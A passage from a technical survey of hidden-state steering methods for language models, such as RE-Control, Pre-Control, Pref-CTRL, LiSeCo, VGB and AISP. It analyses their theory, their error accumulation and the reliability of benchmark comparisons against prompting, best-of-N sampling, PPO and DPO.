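One update with a step size of 0.6 gives $u = (0.2, 0, 0.6)$. The predicted value rises from 0.33 to 1.00, but the true expected value rises only to 0.40. The third coordinate contributes 0.60 of the 0.67 predicted gain, yet changing it has no effect on any token's probability. If the value network's output depended only on that coordinate, the update would raise the prediction without changing the model's behaviour.

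Real output matrices have many more rows than columns, so an edit in any direction probably changes the next-token probabilities at least slightly. The change can still be negligible at a given token if the edit shifts the logits of all the plausible candidates by nearly the same amount. Experiments are needed to show whether trained value networks tend to produce such edits. Either way, a rise in the value network's own prediction is poor evidence that steering has worked.

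Wasted movement is mostly harmless, but a misleading gradient can lower expected value. If hidden states that favoured B coincided with high rewards in training, the network might produce the edit $u = (0, 0.6)$. This raises B to 0.54 and cuts A to 0.30, so expected value falls from 0.33 to 0.30.

### Why one round of policy improvement gives no guarantee

Exact policy improvement never lowers expected reward, and the reason is a sum that telescopes. Follow a steered answer from start to finish and track the base model's true value. It starts at the reward expected without steering and ends at the reward actually received. Averaged over steered answers, the total change is

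$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}\Big[\sum_t \big(J_t(u_t) - J_t(0)\big)\Big]$$

where $J_t$ is the expected value $J$ at token $t$. Making no edit is always an option, so the best signal never makes a term negative, and the sum cannot be negative either.

RE-Control chooses $u$ to raise the value network's prediction at $o_t + u$, without checking that any term in the sum is positive. Training fits that prediction to the next-token average only at unedited states, so an edit can raise the prediction while its term is zero or negative, as with the edit that favoured B.

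Small edits limit the loss of reward at each token, but the losses add up. An average loss of 0.01 per token costs 1.28 points of reward over 128 tokens. A consistent gain of the same size would add as much, so accumulation alone does not mean that RE-Control fails. Experiments are needed to determine whether the learned gradient points toward higher reward often enough.

### How errors build up with length

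More precise results exist for methods that reweight tokens directly. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the value function guiding these methods is slightly wrong. Its theorems do not cover hidden-state edits, but a last-layer edit is a restricted form of reweighting, so the dangers of an inaccurate value function are relevant to it too.

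Their value function also differs from RE-Control's in that it predicts the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ instead of the average reward $r$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty in the usual objective. With $\lambda = 1$, an opening that always leads to a reward of 1 has a value of 2.7. One that leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average reward but a value of 4.2. If these values are exact, we can sample exactly from the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ by multiplying each token's probability by the value of the resulting text, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

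In one of their examples, a base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the reward is for avoiding *c*. The ideal sampler writes *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is *a*. The sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. This is hard to notice in 100 letters, where a fair sampler's count of *a*'s typically varies by about five either way. In 10,000 letters, the surplus is 238 and the usual variation is 50, so the output can almost always be told apart from the ideal sampler's. The strings still avoid *c* and earn full reward, but as they get longer, their distribution moves further from the intended one and loses more variety.

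A delay in the value estimate does more harm. In a second example, each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and the value estimate is correct but one token late. The estimate gives both candidate tokens the same score, so reweighting has no effect and the sampler reproduces the base model. A hidden-state value network that detects a problem only after the token that caused it is in the text would have a similar defect.

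Rohatgi and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the error. If every estimate is within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, the total variation distance from $\pi^*$ is at most $T\sqrt{2 \log \kappa}$ for answers of $T$ tokens. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of answers. If the estimates are also Bellman-consistent, meaning that each equals the average estimate one token later, the factor $T$ disappears. With errors of 1%, the bound for consistent estimates is about 0.14 at any length, while the general bound exceeds 1 at eight tokens and is then useless.

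This modestly favours training on Bellman targets, as RE-Control does, because such training penalises inconsistency. But the regression only reduces inconsistency on average over sampled text, and the theorem requires consistency everywhere. As Rohatgi and colleagues note, learning a value function by regression does not by itself ensure that it is consistent.

A value function can have low average error on the base model's own answers and still fail to steer it. In one constructed case, the average relative error is only $2^{-T/2}$, yet the value function contains no information about the second half of the answer that the target distribution favours. That answer has at least half of the target's probability, but no method using only the base model and this value function can find it reliably. The errors are concentrated on text that the base model hardly ever writes but that successful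 steering would often produce.

Keeping edits small gives some protection against errors in the value function. If no answer becomes more than $C$ times as likely as before, the value function's average error on steered text is at most $C$ times its average error on the base model's text. But $C$ can grow quickly with answer length. Making each token 5% more likely multiplies the probability of a 128-token answer by about 500. This argument applies only to value functions that take text as input, not to a network evaluated at edited hidden states.

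### What backtracking repairs

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB that can erase tokens. At each step, it leaves the text unchanged with probability one half. Otherwise, it either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the estimated value of the longer text, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current text. If the current text has a high estimated value but its continuations score poorly, VGB is more likely to delete a token than to add one.

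Backtracking fixes the problem in the delayed example. The estimate doesn't help in choosing a token, but one step later it shows whether the choice was good. When VGB moves from a partial string, it deletes a final 0 about 65% of the time and a final 1 about 41% of the time, so 1s tend to remain.

The main theorem assumes that the estimates are within a constant factor of the truth for every partial answer and that the exact reward is available for finished ones. Under these assumptions, VGB's finished answers come as close to $\pi^*$ as desired, without the build-up of error. The number of steps grows roughly as $T^2$ for each run, and as $T^3$ in total, because a run may stop at an unfinished answer and need repeating. A modified version reduces the total to $T^2$, which for 128 tokens is about 16,000 steps before constant factors, compared with 128 for ordinary generation.

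A second theorem replaces the constant-factor condition with a bound on average error under the target distribution and does not need exact rewards. Its weaker guarantee is that VGB gives most of the target's typical answers a probability not too far below the target's. Best-of-N sampling on top of VGB can then recover high-reward answers if the reward can be evaluated.

One experiment tested VGB on writing test cases for a Python function, using a small network that took the pooled hidden states of Qwen-2.5-0.5B as its value function. Compared with token-by-token sampling, VGB cut the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70. It made no clear difference to the types of object in the tests or the number of distinct tests, so its practical benefit was limited. RE-Control never deletes a token, so it would need a different generation loop to use VGB.

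### Guarantees for constrained edits

Another approach is to require the edited state to meet a condition. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train a linear probe at each layer to predict an attribute of the text, such as toxicity, from the hidden state $x$. For a probe $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ and a maximum allowed score $p$, they prove that the smallest edit that meets the limit is

$$\theta = \frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

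when the score is too high, and zero otherwise. If $w = (3, 4)$ and $w \cdot x = 2$, the probe gives a toxicity score of 0.88. Reducing it to 0.1 takes an edit of length 0.84, and the formula finds it in one step, without backpropagation. RE-Control, by contrast, always applies its full number of updates.

The guarantee covers only the probe's score. In the three-token example, a controller could exactly meet a condition on predicted value by moving only the coordinate that $W$ ignores, which would leave the output unchanged. Cheng and Amo Alonso avoid the last-layer form of this problem by editing all layers after the eighth, where an edit can affect later computation. But to extend the guarantee to the text, they still have to assume that the attribute is linearly represented and that the probe matches the combined effect of the remaining layers and the attribute scorer at every point in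 the hidden space, including points the model never reaches. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. They also choose the smallest edit separately at each layer, which may not give the smallest total edit.

In their experiments on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the edited states always landed in the required range, but this did not eliminate toxic or negative text, even with extreme limits. Tighter limits did reduce it. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

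Steering from English to Spanish worked better, at least on familiar text. A language classifier rated the outputs' probability of being Spanish at 0.99 on average for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. On computer code prompts, which the probes had not been trained on, the averages were 0.89 for Llama, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.29 for Gemma. On unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often switched to another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese.

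## Benchmark experiments by the methods' own authors

Experiments are needed to show whether the gradient of a trained value network usually leads to better answers. The controllers' developers ran the first ones. They also chose the baselines and tuned the settings, so their results show each method under favourable conditions.

### RE-Control against prompting, static steering and controlled decoding

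Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with four alternatives on three chat models, Vicuna-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Prompting opens the conversation with a statement that the assistant gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Static steering adds the fixed regression direction described earlier, at a strength chosen on validation prompts. The other two are forms of controlled decoding. Reward-guided decoding scores ten candidate tokens at each step with the full reward model. It requires the base model and the reward model to share a tokenizer, so it could not be used with Falcon-7B or Llama3-8B. Prefix-scored decoding replaces the reward model with a value function, in this case the one trained for RE-Control.

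GPT-4 judged answers to 300 HH-RLHF prompts. The paper doesn't give a separate prompt count for SHP, but every SHP win rate is a multiple of a third of a percentage point, which is consistent with 300 prompts. The table shows win rates in percent, with average reward in brackets.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.6 (5.89) | 42.3 (3.44) | 40.3 (−5.68) | 56.3 (−4.64) |
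| Static steering | 64.3 (5.91) | 52.6 (3.45) | 49.3 (−5.65) | 57.0 (−4.49) |
| Reward-guided decoding | 72.3 (5.46) | – | 55.6 (−5.65) | – |
| Prefix-scored decoding | 74.6 (6.11) | 49.6 (4.40) | 41.0 (−5.62) | 64.0 (−4.41) |
| RE-Control | 75.6 (6.21) | 58.0 (3.51) | 58.0 (−5.38) | 71.0 (−4.39) |
| Prompting | 66.0 (5.91) | 52.3 (4.01) | 56.6 (−4.83) | 59.6 (−4.45) |
| Prefix-scored decoding with prompting | 74.3 (6.12) | 51.6 (3.62) | 56.3 (−4.88) | 68.0 (−4.25) |
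| RE-Control with prompting | 80.3 (6.27) | 62.6 (4.08) | 63.6 (−4.63) | 77.0 (−4.14) |

RE-Control has the highest win rate in every column, with and without the extra prompt. Kong and colleagues give no error bars, on the grounds that computing them would have cost too much. Repeated training runs would indeed be expensive, but the error that comes from judging only 300 prompts follows from a formula. A win rate of 75% has a standard error of 2.5 points. For the gap between two methods the error is 3.5 to 4 points, so a gap has to reach seven or eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. (A test that pairs the two verdicts on each prompt could detect smaller gaps, but it needs the individual verdicts.)

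By this standard, RE-Control clearly beats the unsteered base model in all four columns, by about 15 to 18 points. It also clearly beats static steering in every column except Falcon-7B, where the gap is 5.4 points. Its lead over prefix-scored decoding is less certain. The lead is 17 points for Vicuna-7B on SHP, a borderline 8.4 for Falcon-7B and 7.0 for Llama3-8B, and only one point, or three prompts out of 300, for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. Reward-guided decoding is within the margin of error of RE-Control in both columns that include it.

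Kong and colleagues write that RE-Control with prompting outperforms the strongest baseline by 7.6%, 19.0%, 12.4% and 13.2%. These are relative gains, so they look larger than the differences in the paper's table, which are 5.7, 10.0, 7.0 and 9.0 percentage points. The 7.6% figure, for example, comes from dividing 80.3 by 74.6. In two of the four cases, the strongest baseline ran without the helpful prompt, so part of the gap may be due to the prompt.

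An instruction of this kind is easy to add, so the useful comparison is between a model with the instruction alone and one with both the instruction and steering. Steering adds 14.3 points for Vicuna-7B and 10.3 for Falcon-7B on HH-RLHF, and 7.0 for Vicuna-7B and 17.4 for Llama3-8B on SHP. All but the 7.0-point gain are larger than chance would readily explain, and together they are the paper's strongest result. But on SHP, the instruction alone raised Vicuna-7B's average reward more than RE-Control alone did (0.85 versus 0.30).

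#### One value function used in two ways

Prefix-scored decoding and RE-Control used the same value function, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each one uses it. Editing the last layer is a restricted way of reweighting next-token probabilities, so RE-Control's lead is unlikely to come from greater freedom over the next token. However, prefix-scored decoding did lose some flexibility because it was limited to ten candidates.

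Tuning is a more likely cause of the 17-point gap. Kong and colleagues chose RE-Control's step size and number of updates on validation prompts, separately for each model and dataset. For controlled decoding, they kept the public code's default settings, including a weight of 1 on the score. That weight seems to have been too small to have much effect on SHP, where prefix-scored decoding raised Vicuna-7B's win rate only from 40.3% to 41.0% and its average reward from −5.68 to −5.62. A larger weight might have closed part of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that gradient edits guided by a value function can work well, but not that they work better than well-tuned controlled decoding.

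#### When the reward model and the judge disagree

For Falcon-7B, prefix-scored decoding raised the average reward from 3.44 to 4.40, while RE-Control raised it by only 0.07. But RE-Control had the higher win rate when GPT-4 judged the outputs, at 58.0% compared with 49.6%. Prefix-scored decoding also reduced diversity from 0.705 to 0.648 and coherence from 0.613 to 0.575, while RE-Control barely changed either. This pattern fits overoptimisation, but only a mild case, because prefix-scored decoding still had a higher win rate than the base model (42.3%).

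On Falcon-7B, RE-Control raised the reward by 0.07. If the preference formula from the background section holds, this gain means that people would prefer the steered answer to the unsteered one about 52% of the time. Yet the win rate against the reference answer rose by nearly 16 points. Either GPT-4's judgments captured an improvement that the reward model's scores did not, or they reflected something other than quality.

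Longer, more detailed answers may well explain some of RE-Control's gain. GPT-4 was instructed to rate "level of detail" alongside helpfulness and harmlessness, and not to mark an answer down for being cut off. In three of the paper's seven printed examples, the base model gives one sentence or less and RE-Control gives a full paragraph. In one of these, a user wants a gun that is easy to hide. Both answers refuse, but RE-Control's goes on to discuss the law and emergency services. In three other examples, the steered answer is shorter. The results don't include average answer lengths, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from longer answers.

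Win rate and average reward also diverge for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF. Reward-guided decoding raised the win rate by almost 15 points but lowered the average reward from 5.89 to 5.46, even though it used that same reward model at every token. The average reward probably fell because the reward model had to score unfinished text. Prefix-scored decoding, which uses a value function instead, raised the average reward in this setting.

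### Pre-Control: steering towards a chosen level

A user may want an answer that is fully correct but only moderately detailed, and a controller that maximises a reward can't aim for a moderate level. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pre-Control, which steers each attribute toward a target level instead of maximising it. Three of the researchers had previously worked on RE-Control.

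The method rescales the reward to lie between 0 and 1, and the user picks a target $\tau$ in that range. At each token, the controller moves the last-layer hidden state to reduce the squared distance between the predicted score and the target:

$$o_t \leftarrow o_t - \alpha \nabla \big(V_\phi(o_t) - \tau\big)^2 = o_t - 2\alpha \big(V_\phi(o_t) - \tau\big) \nabla V_\phi(o_t)$$

The update has the same direction as RE-Control's when the prediction is below the target and the opposite direction when it is above. With a target of 0.8, the update raises a prediction of 0.5 and lowers a prediction of 0.9. The second update is a third as large as the first if the value network's gradient is the same. Updates stop once the prediction has stayed within 0.0001 of the target for ten consecutive steps, whereas RE-Control has no such stopping point. Like the LiSeCo guarantee, this rule constrains only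 a prediction, so if the value network is wrong about the edited state, the controller stops at a state whose actual value is off target.

When the method steers several attributes at once, the value network outputs a score for each, and the controller reduces the sum of the squared distances. Zhang and colleagues weighted all attributes equally.

The update also leaves out part of the stated objective, which is to minimise the expected squared distance between the finished answer's score $\hat{R}$ and the target. That quantity has two parts:

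$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{R} - \tau)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}] - \tau\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{R})$$

The value network predicts the average score, so the controller corrects only the gap between that average and the target. Suppose the target is 0.5 and the text so far leads to a score of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise. The predicted average matches the target, so the controller does nothing, yet every finished answer misses by 0.5. Later edits can still help once the text clearly leads to one of the two scores.

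#### A training target that looks further ahead

Pre-Control also changes how the value network learns. In place of RE-Control's one-token targets, Zhang and colleagues used TD(λ), a standard technique from reinforcement learning that averages over many later predictions:

$$G_t = (1-\lambda) \sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{n-1} V_\phi(o_{t+n}) + \lambda^{T-t-1}\, r_T$$

Here $G_t$ is the training target for the state at token $t$, $r_T$ is the score of the finished answer, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the KL penalty. The weights sum to 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives RE-Control's one-token target, while $\lambda = 1$ trains the value function to predict the final score directly from every state. Zhang and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.9$.

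For example, a state might be three tokens before the end of an answer that scores 0.8, with the network predicting 0.4 and 0.6 for the two states in between. RE-Control would train the first state's prediction towards 0.4, the prediction for the next state. TD(λ) would train it towards 0.74, the weighted sum of the two predictions (weights 0.10 and 0.09) and the true score (weight 0.81). The true score dominates near the end of an answer. Fifty tokens from the end, its weight is only about 0.6%, so the target consists almost entirely of the network's own estimates, but these are for states about ten tokens ahead on average instead of one.

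#### Success rates on five attributes at once

The experiments used two small chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini, and two datasets of answers rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. HelpSteer2, which covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, provided 519 test prompts. Code-UltraFeedback, which covers programming qualities such as style and readability, provided 1,000. A public reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers for both training and the final evaluation, so the evaluation was not independent of the training.

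Success means that all five scores match the target. Zhang and colleagues excluded the prompts on which the base model already matched the target, and the success rate is the share of the remaining prompts on which the steered model matches it. MAT-Steer, in the table below, is a static method that learns a separate steering vector for each attribute and makes the vectors orthogonal to limit interference between attributes. A simpler static method performed worse than MAT-Steer in every case.

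| Base model | Dataset and target | Prompting | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HelpSteer2 (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HelpSteer2 (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code-UltraFeedback (all 3) | 6.8% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code-UltraFeedback (all 2) | 6.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
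| Phi-4-mini | HelpSteer2 (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | HelpSteer2 (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 5.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | Code-UltraFeedback (all 3) | 9.5% | 17.3% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Code-UltraFeedback (all 2) | 2.2% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 22.3% |

Pre-Control ranks first in every row, but it usually misses the target, and on HelpSteer2 it fails on more than 90% of these prompts. With at most 519 prompts, a rate of 8% has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, so the HelpSteer2 leads could be due to chance. The leads for the all-2 code target are too large to be due to chance. Success was even lower for less common targets, falling to 1.8% for Llama-3.2-3B when the HelpSteer2 target was (4, 4, 4, 3, 3), and to 2.8% when the code target was (2, 3, 3, 2, 3).

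Summed over the five attributes, the average distance between Llama-3.2-3B's answers and the first HelpSteer2 target was 2.19 points before steering and 2.16 after. For the all-2 code target, the average distance fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.1 times the best baseline. That ratio matches 30.7% against 6.1% for prompting, which was the weakest baseline in that row. Against the best baseline, the largest ratio in the table is 2.7, in the last row. The paper also gives two sets of figures for Phi-4-mini on code. The main table has 26.2% and 22.3%, while the fuller list of results has 24.1% and 24.8%, respectively. The ranking is the same in both.

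Two features of the comparison make the cause of the gains hard to identify. First, RE-Control is tested with its original objective and training rule, and Pre-Control changes both, so the results don't separate the effect of the target from that of TD(λ). RE-Control's objective pushes scores upward, so it is not surprising that it rarely produces answers rated 2 on everything. Second, the filter keeps only prompts on which the base model failed. If the model samples its answers at random, an unsteered second attempt would sometimes succeed too, but the comparison doesn't include one as a baseline.

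Repeating the procedure improved the results. Zhang and colleagues appended the steered answer to the prompt, asked the question again and steered the new answer. After three rounds on HelpSteer2, Pre-Control had brought nearly 80 prompts to the higher target and about 65 to the lower one. Prompting and RE-Control stopped improving after the second round.

A controller with adjustable targets can also map trade-offs between attributes. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers that no other answer beats on one attribute without losing on another. Zhang and colleagues sampled unsteered answers, found the frontier between coherence and complexity, and used Pre-Control to target the gaps in it. The number of frontier points rose from 29 to 69, compared with 45 when they searched a regular grid of settings. The hypervolume, which measures how much of the score space the frontier dominates, rose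 from 7.03 to 12.66, compared with 7.54 for the grid. A low success rate is acceptable for this use because an answer that misses its target may still fill a different gap.

### Pref-CTRL: training the value function on pairs

RE-Control uses the human comparisons in HH-RLHF and SHP only through the reward model. *Pref-CTRL*, published in July 2026 by a group at the University of Technology Sydney, also trains the value network on those comparisons and leaves the controller unchanged.

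For each pair in the dataset, the frozen base model reads the preferred answer and the rejected one, and the software takes the last-layer hidden state at the end of each. Call these states $o^{\text{pref}}$ and $o^{\text{rej}}$, and let $o^{\text{gen}}$ be the final state of the answer that the base model wrote itself. Two new terms join RE-Control's regression loss, with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V_\phi(o^{\text{pref}}) - V_\phi(o^{\text{rej}})\big)$$

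$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(V_\phi(o^{\text{gen}}) - V_\phi(o^{\text{pref}})\big)^2$$

The margin loss has the same form as the loss used to train reward models. It is 0.69 when the two values are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer's value is higher by 1, and 0.13 when it is higher by 2. *Pref-CTRL* presents the second term, the regulariser, as a guard against overoptimisation.

Judging from the formulas, the regulariser may also help set the overall level of the values. The margin loss, like the reward-model loss, does not fix that level. The regulariser ties the preferred answer's value to that of the generated answer, which the regression in turn ties to the reward model's scale. The drawback is that this can shrink a difference in value that should be large. Suppose the generated answer has a value of −3, the preferred answer −1 and the rejected answer −1.5. The margin loss is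 then 0.47, while the regulariser is 4, so training mostly pulls the values of the generated and preferred answers together, even if the preferred answer really is much better. The theory behind RE-Control assumes that the network purely estimates expected reward, which is no longer the case after this training.

Both new terms also apply only at the end of each answer, but the controller needs gradients at every token. What the network learns from the pairs affects its value estimates for earlier states only through the regression targets and the shared weights.

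#### Gains over a rerun RE-Control

The experiments used Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with UltraRM as the reward model for both datasets. GPT-5.1, Llama-3.3-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged answers to 1,000 test prompts from each dataset against the human-preferred answers. The table gives win rates under GPT-5.1, with average reward in brackets. The discussion of fine-tuning below uses the last column.

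| Base model and dataset | RE-Control | Margin loss only | Margin loss and regulariser | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 53.5 (−2.65) | 50.2 (−2.61) | 53.7 (−2.45) | 56.3 (−2.34) |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 60.9 (−2.30) | 59.9 (−2.38) | 61.4 (−2.17) | 65.8 (−2.15) |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 73.3 (−5.41) | 72.4 (−5.36) | 74.6 (−5.29) | 81.2 (−5.59) |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 73.1 (−4.32) | 73.2 (−4.30) | 73.6 (−4.27) | 75.8 (−4.30) |

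The full method beats RE-Control in all twelve comparisons (four settings, each scored by three judges), but the median gain is only about half a point. Under GPT-5.1 the gains are 0.2, 0.5, 1.3 and 0.5 points. The other two judges gave a larger gain in one setting, Vicuna-7B on SHP, where the win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.5% under Llama and from 66.7% to 70.0% under DeepSeek. The consistency is some evidence of an improvement, but the twelve comparisons aren't independent because the judges rated the same answers.

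*Pref-CTRL* reports that all these gains are statistically significant at the 5% level by a paired bootstrap test. That is hard to reconcile with the smallest gain, from 53.5% to 53.7%, which is a net change of two prompts in a thousand. Even if those were the only two prompts on which the verdict changed, about 13% of bootstrap resamples would contain neither and show no gain. The test may have used the judges' scores from 1 to 10 instead of wins and losses, in which case the significance applies to scores, not win rates.

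The ablations suggest that the margin loss and the regulariser work better together than either does alone. With only the margin loss, Vicuna-7B's average reward rose on both datasets, but its win rate under GPT-5.1 fell by 3.3 points on SHP and 0.9 on HH-RLHF. *Pref-CTRL* attributes such drops to overoptimisation, since the margin loss rewards exaggerated differences. The SHP result depends on the judge, however, since the margin-only version beat RE-Control by 5.4 points under Llama. The regulariser alone, reported for Vicuna-7B on SHP, lowered the average reward from −2.65 to −2.88 and the GPT-5.1 win rate to 51.7%.

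Both methods used the same step size and number of updates. But a margin loss that spreads values apart may well steepen the gradient, so the same settings would produce larger edits. Some of the gain could therefore come from a change in the size of the edits rather than from better direction. Tuning each method separately would help distinguish the two effects.

The table also has no row for the unsteered base model, so the results only compare one controller with another. They don't independently confirm the 15-to-18-point gains that Kong and colleagues reported over no steering.

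For Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF, *Pref-CTRL* adds two further baselines, best-of-N sampling and conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a fixed vector only when the prompt meets a learned condition. Pref-CTRL scored above best-of-N under all three judges. CAST had a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL under Llama (86.0% to 85.7%) and GPT-5.1 (74.7% to 73.6%), but a lower one under DeepSeek (79.9% to 84.3%). Pref-CTRL therefore showed no clear advantage over CAST, a much simpler edit, despite using a learned value function and a hundred gradient steps per token.

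### Comparisons with PPO and DPO

Hidden-state control appeals mainly as a substitute for fine-tuning, so the comparison with PPO and DPO matters more than the ranking of one controller over another. Kong and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF with both, using LoRA:

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.894 | 0.816 | 0.568 |
| DPO | 6.048 | 0.807 | 0.567 |
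| PPO | 6.089 | 0.815 | 0.559 |
| RE-Control | 6.214 | 0.824 | 0.579 |

RE-Control raised the average reward by 0.32, compared with 0.20 for PPO and 0.15 for DPO. Kong and colleagues conclude that it is "a competitive alternative" to LoRA fine-tuning. They still recommend fine-tuning to users who need fast responses, because most of the computation for fine-tuning happens before the model is used.

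Measuring average reward favors RE-Control here, because its training and settings both depend on the reward model that gives the scores. DPO never uses this reward model, so its answers could score lower even if people liked them better.

PPO's small gain is puzzling, because PPO optimises the reward model and isn't limited to shifting next-token scores. A well-tuned PPO run should reach a higher reward than RE-Control's 6.21, though quality might suffer. The most likely explanation is that this run stopped early or had poor settings. Kong and colleagues list one configuration for each fine-tuning method and don't report searching over alternatives. Both methods used LoRA matrices of rank 8, which is small, and DPO had a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is low for LoRA.

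*Pref-CTRL* ran DPO with a learning rate five times higher but otherwise similar settings, and DPO fine-tuning usually came out ahead. With GPT-5.1 as judge, DPO beat the full Pref-CTRL method in all four settings, by 2.6, 4.4, 6.6 and 2.2 points. The largest gap, 81.2% against 74.6% for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, is more than three standard errors. The 4.4-point gap for Hermes-3-8B on SHP is about two standard errors, and the other two gaps could be due to chance. DPO also won in three of the four settings with Llama as judge, and in three of the four with DeepSeek. The clearest exception is Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF, where Pref-CTRL scored 84.3% to DPO's 78.7% with DeepSeek as judge.

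The methods rank differently by average reward. DPO scored higher than Pref-CTRL on SHP, but Pref-CTRL scored higher on HH-RLHF with both base models. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna-7B, DPO had the best win rate under all three judges but the worst average reward in its group. The original RE-Control also had a higher average reward than DPO in this setting (−5.41 against −5.59), which agrees with the 2024 result despite the different reward model. The 2024 result therefore seems to be real, but it concerns only the score that the controllers optimise.

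If steering beats a lightly trained LoRA baseline, the result applies only to that run, because longer training, larger matrices or a better learning rate might reverse it. A win for the baseline is stronger evidence, since a better-trained one would probably also beat steering. The LoRA runs in *Pref-CTRL* were light. Their 10,000 steps at an effective batch size of 16 cover 160,000 pairs, which is about one pass through HH-RLHF and less than half of SHP. The evidence for DPO is therefore more robust than the evidence against it, though a controller could also improve with more tuning.

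RE-Control's savings in training are also less clear than the network sizes suggest, because it needs a generated and scored answer for every training prompt, while DPO needs only preference pairs. RE-Control has the greatest advantage when a program or model can score answers for a new goal but no preference pairs are available, or when the developer can't change the weights of a model that many users share.

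Steering and preference training can also be combined. Meta had already trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on preferences before Kong and colleagues steered it, and its win rate on SHP still rose from 56.3% to 71.0%. Neither paper applied its controller to its own DPO model, which would show more directly whether the gains are additive. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on answers produced by Pre-Control so that the finished model needed no steering. With 15,000 such examples, the model's Pareto frontier reached a hypervolume of 16.81, against 15.27 for a model trained on 50,000 examples from best-of-N sampling. If this result holds more widely, a controller may be more useful for generating training data than as a permanent part of the system.

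The base models in these experiments all have between three and eight billion parameters, and the newest dates from early 2025. Vicuna-7B, the only one in both of the DPO comparisons, comes from 2023 and often gives evasive or careless answers that are easy to improve. A model that already answers such prompts well leaves less room for improvement, although the Llama3-8B result suggests that the gains don't vanish after ordinary preference training. The tasks are also limited, since HH-RLHF and SHP ask for a single reply, which these experiments cut off at 128 or 256 tokens. Current models often work through thousands of tokens of reasoning and many tool calls before finishing, so a value function would have to predict the reward much further ahead, and small errors in its gradient could accumulate over many more tokens.

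## Tests by rival groups against best-of-N and other samplers

Best-of-N sampling is the obvious alternative to a hidden-state controller because it uses the same reward model and takes only a few lines of code. Kong and colleagues did not include it among their baselines for RE-Control, so their experiments don't show whether a trained value network and dozens of gradient steps per token improve results more than a few extra samples would. Three later groups, each promoting its own method, have compared RE-Control or a method derived from it with other ways of searching for high-reward answers.

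### AISP: noise and selection in place of a value function

Kanai and colleagues edit the same last-layer hidden state as RE-Control but find the edits by trial and error, without training anything. Their method is called adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP). It starts afresh on every prompt and uses "plans", each of which holds one noise vector for every token position in the answer:

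1. Draw 32 plans. The vector $v_t$ for position $t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $u_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. All the means start at zero.
2. Generate one answer per plan, adding $v_t$ to the hidden state at position $t$ and always taking the highest-scoring token. The noise replaces the usual random sampling.
3. Score the 32 finished answers with the reward model.
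4. Give plan $i$ a weight proportional to

$$w_i \propto \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t u_t \cdot v_t^i\Big)$$

5. Replace each mean $u_t$ with the weighted average of the 32 vectors for that position.
6. Repeat for 32 rounds and return the best of the 1,024 answers.

In the first round the means are zero, so the weights depend only on the reward. With $\lambda = 0.3$, a typical setting in the experiments, three answers with rewards of −3, −2 and −1 get weights of about 0.1%, 3% and 96%. The next round therefore searches mostly around the noise that produced the best answer. In later rounds, the second term in the exponent lowers the weight of plans that push further in the direction the means have already moved.

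AISP sets its edits by token position, so the mean for token 40 is the same whatever the first 39 tokens are. RE-Control instead computes each edit from the current hidden state. AISP compensates by testing each plan on complete answers, so it never relies on a predicted reward.

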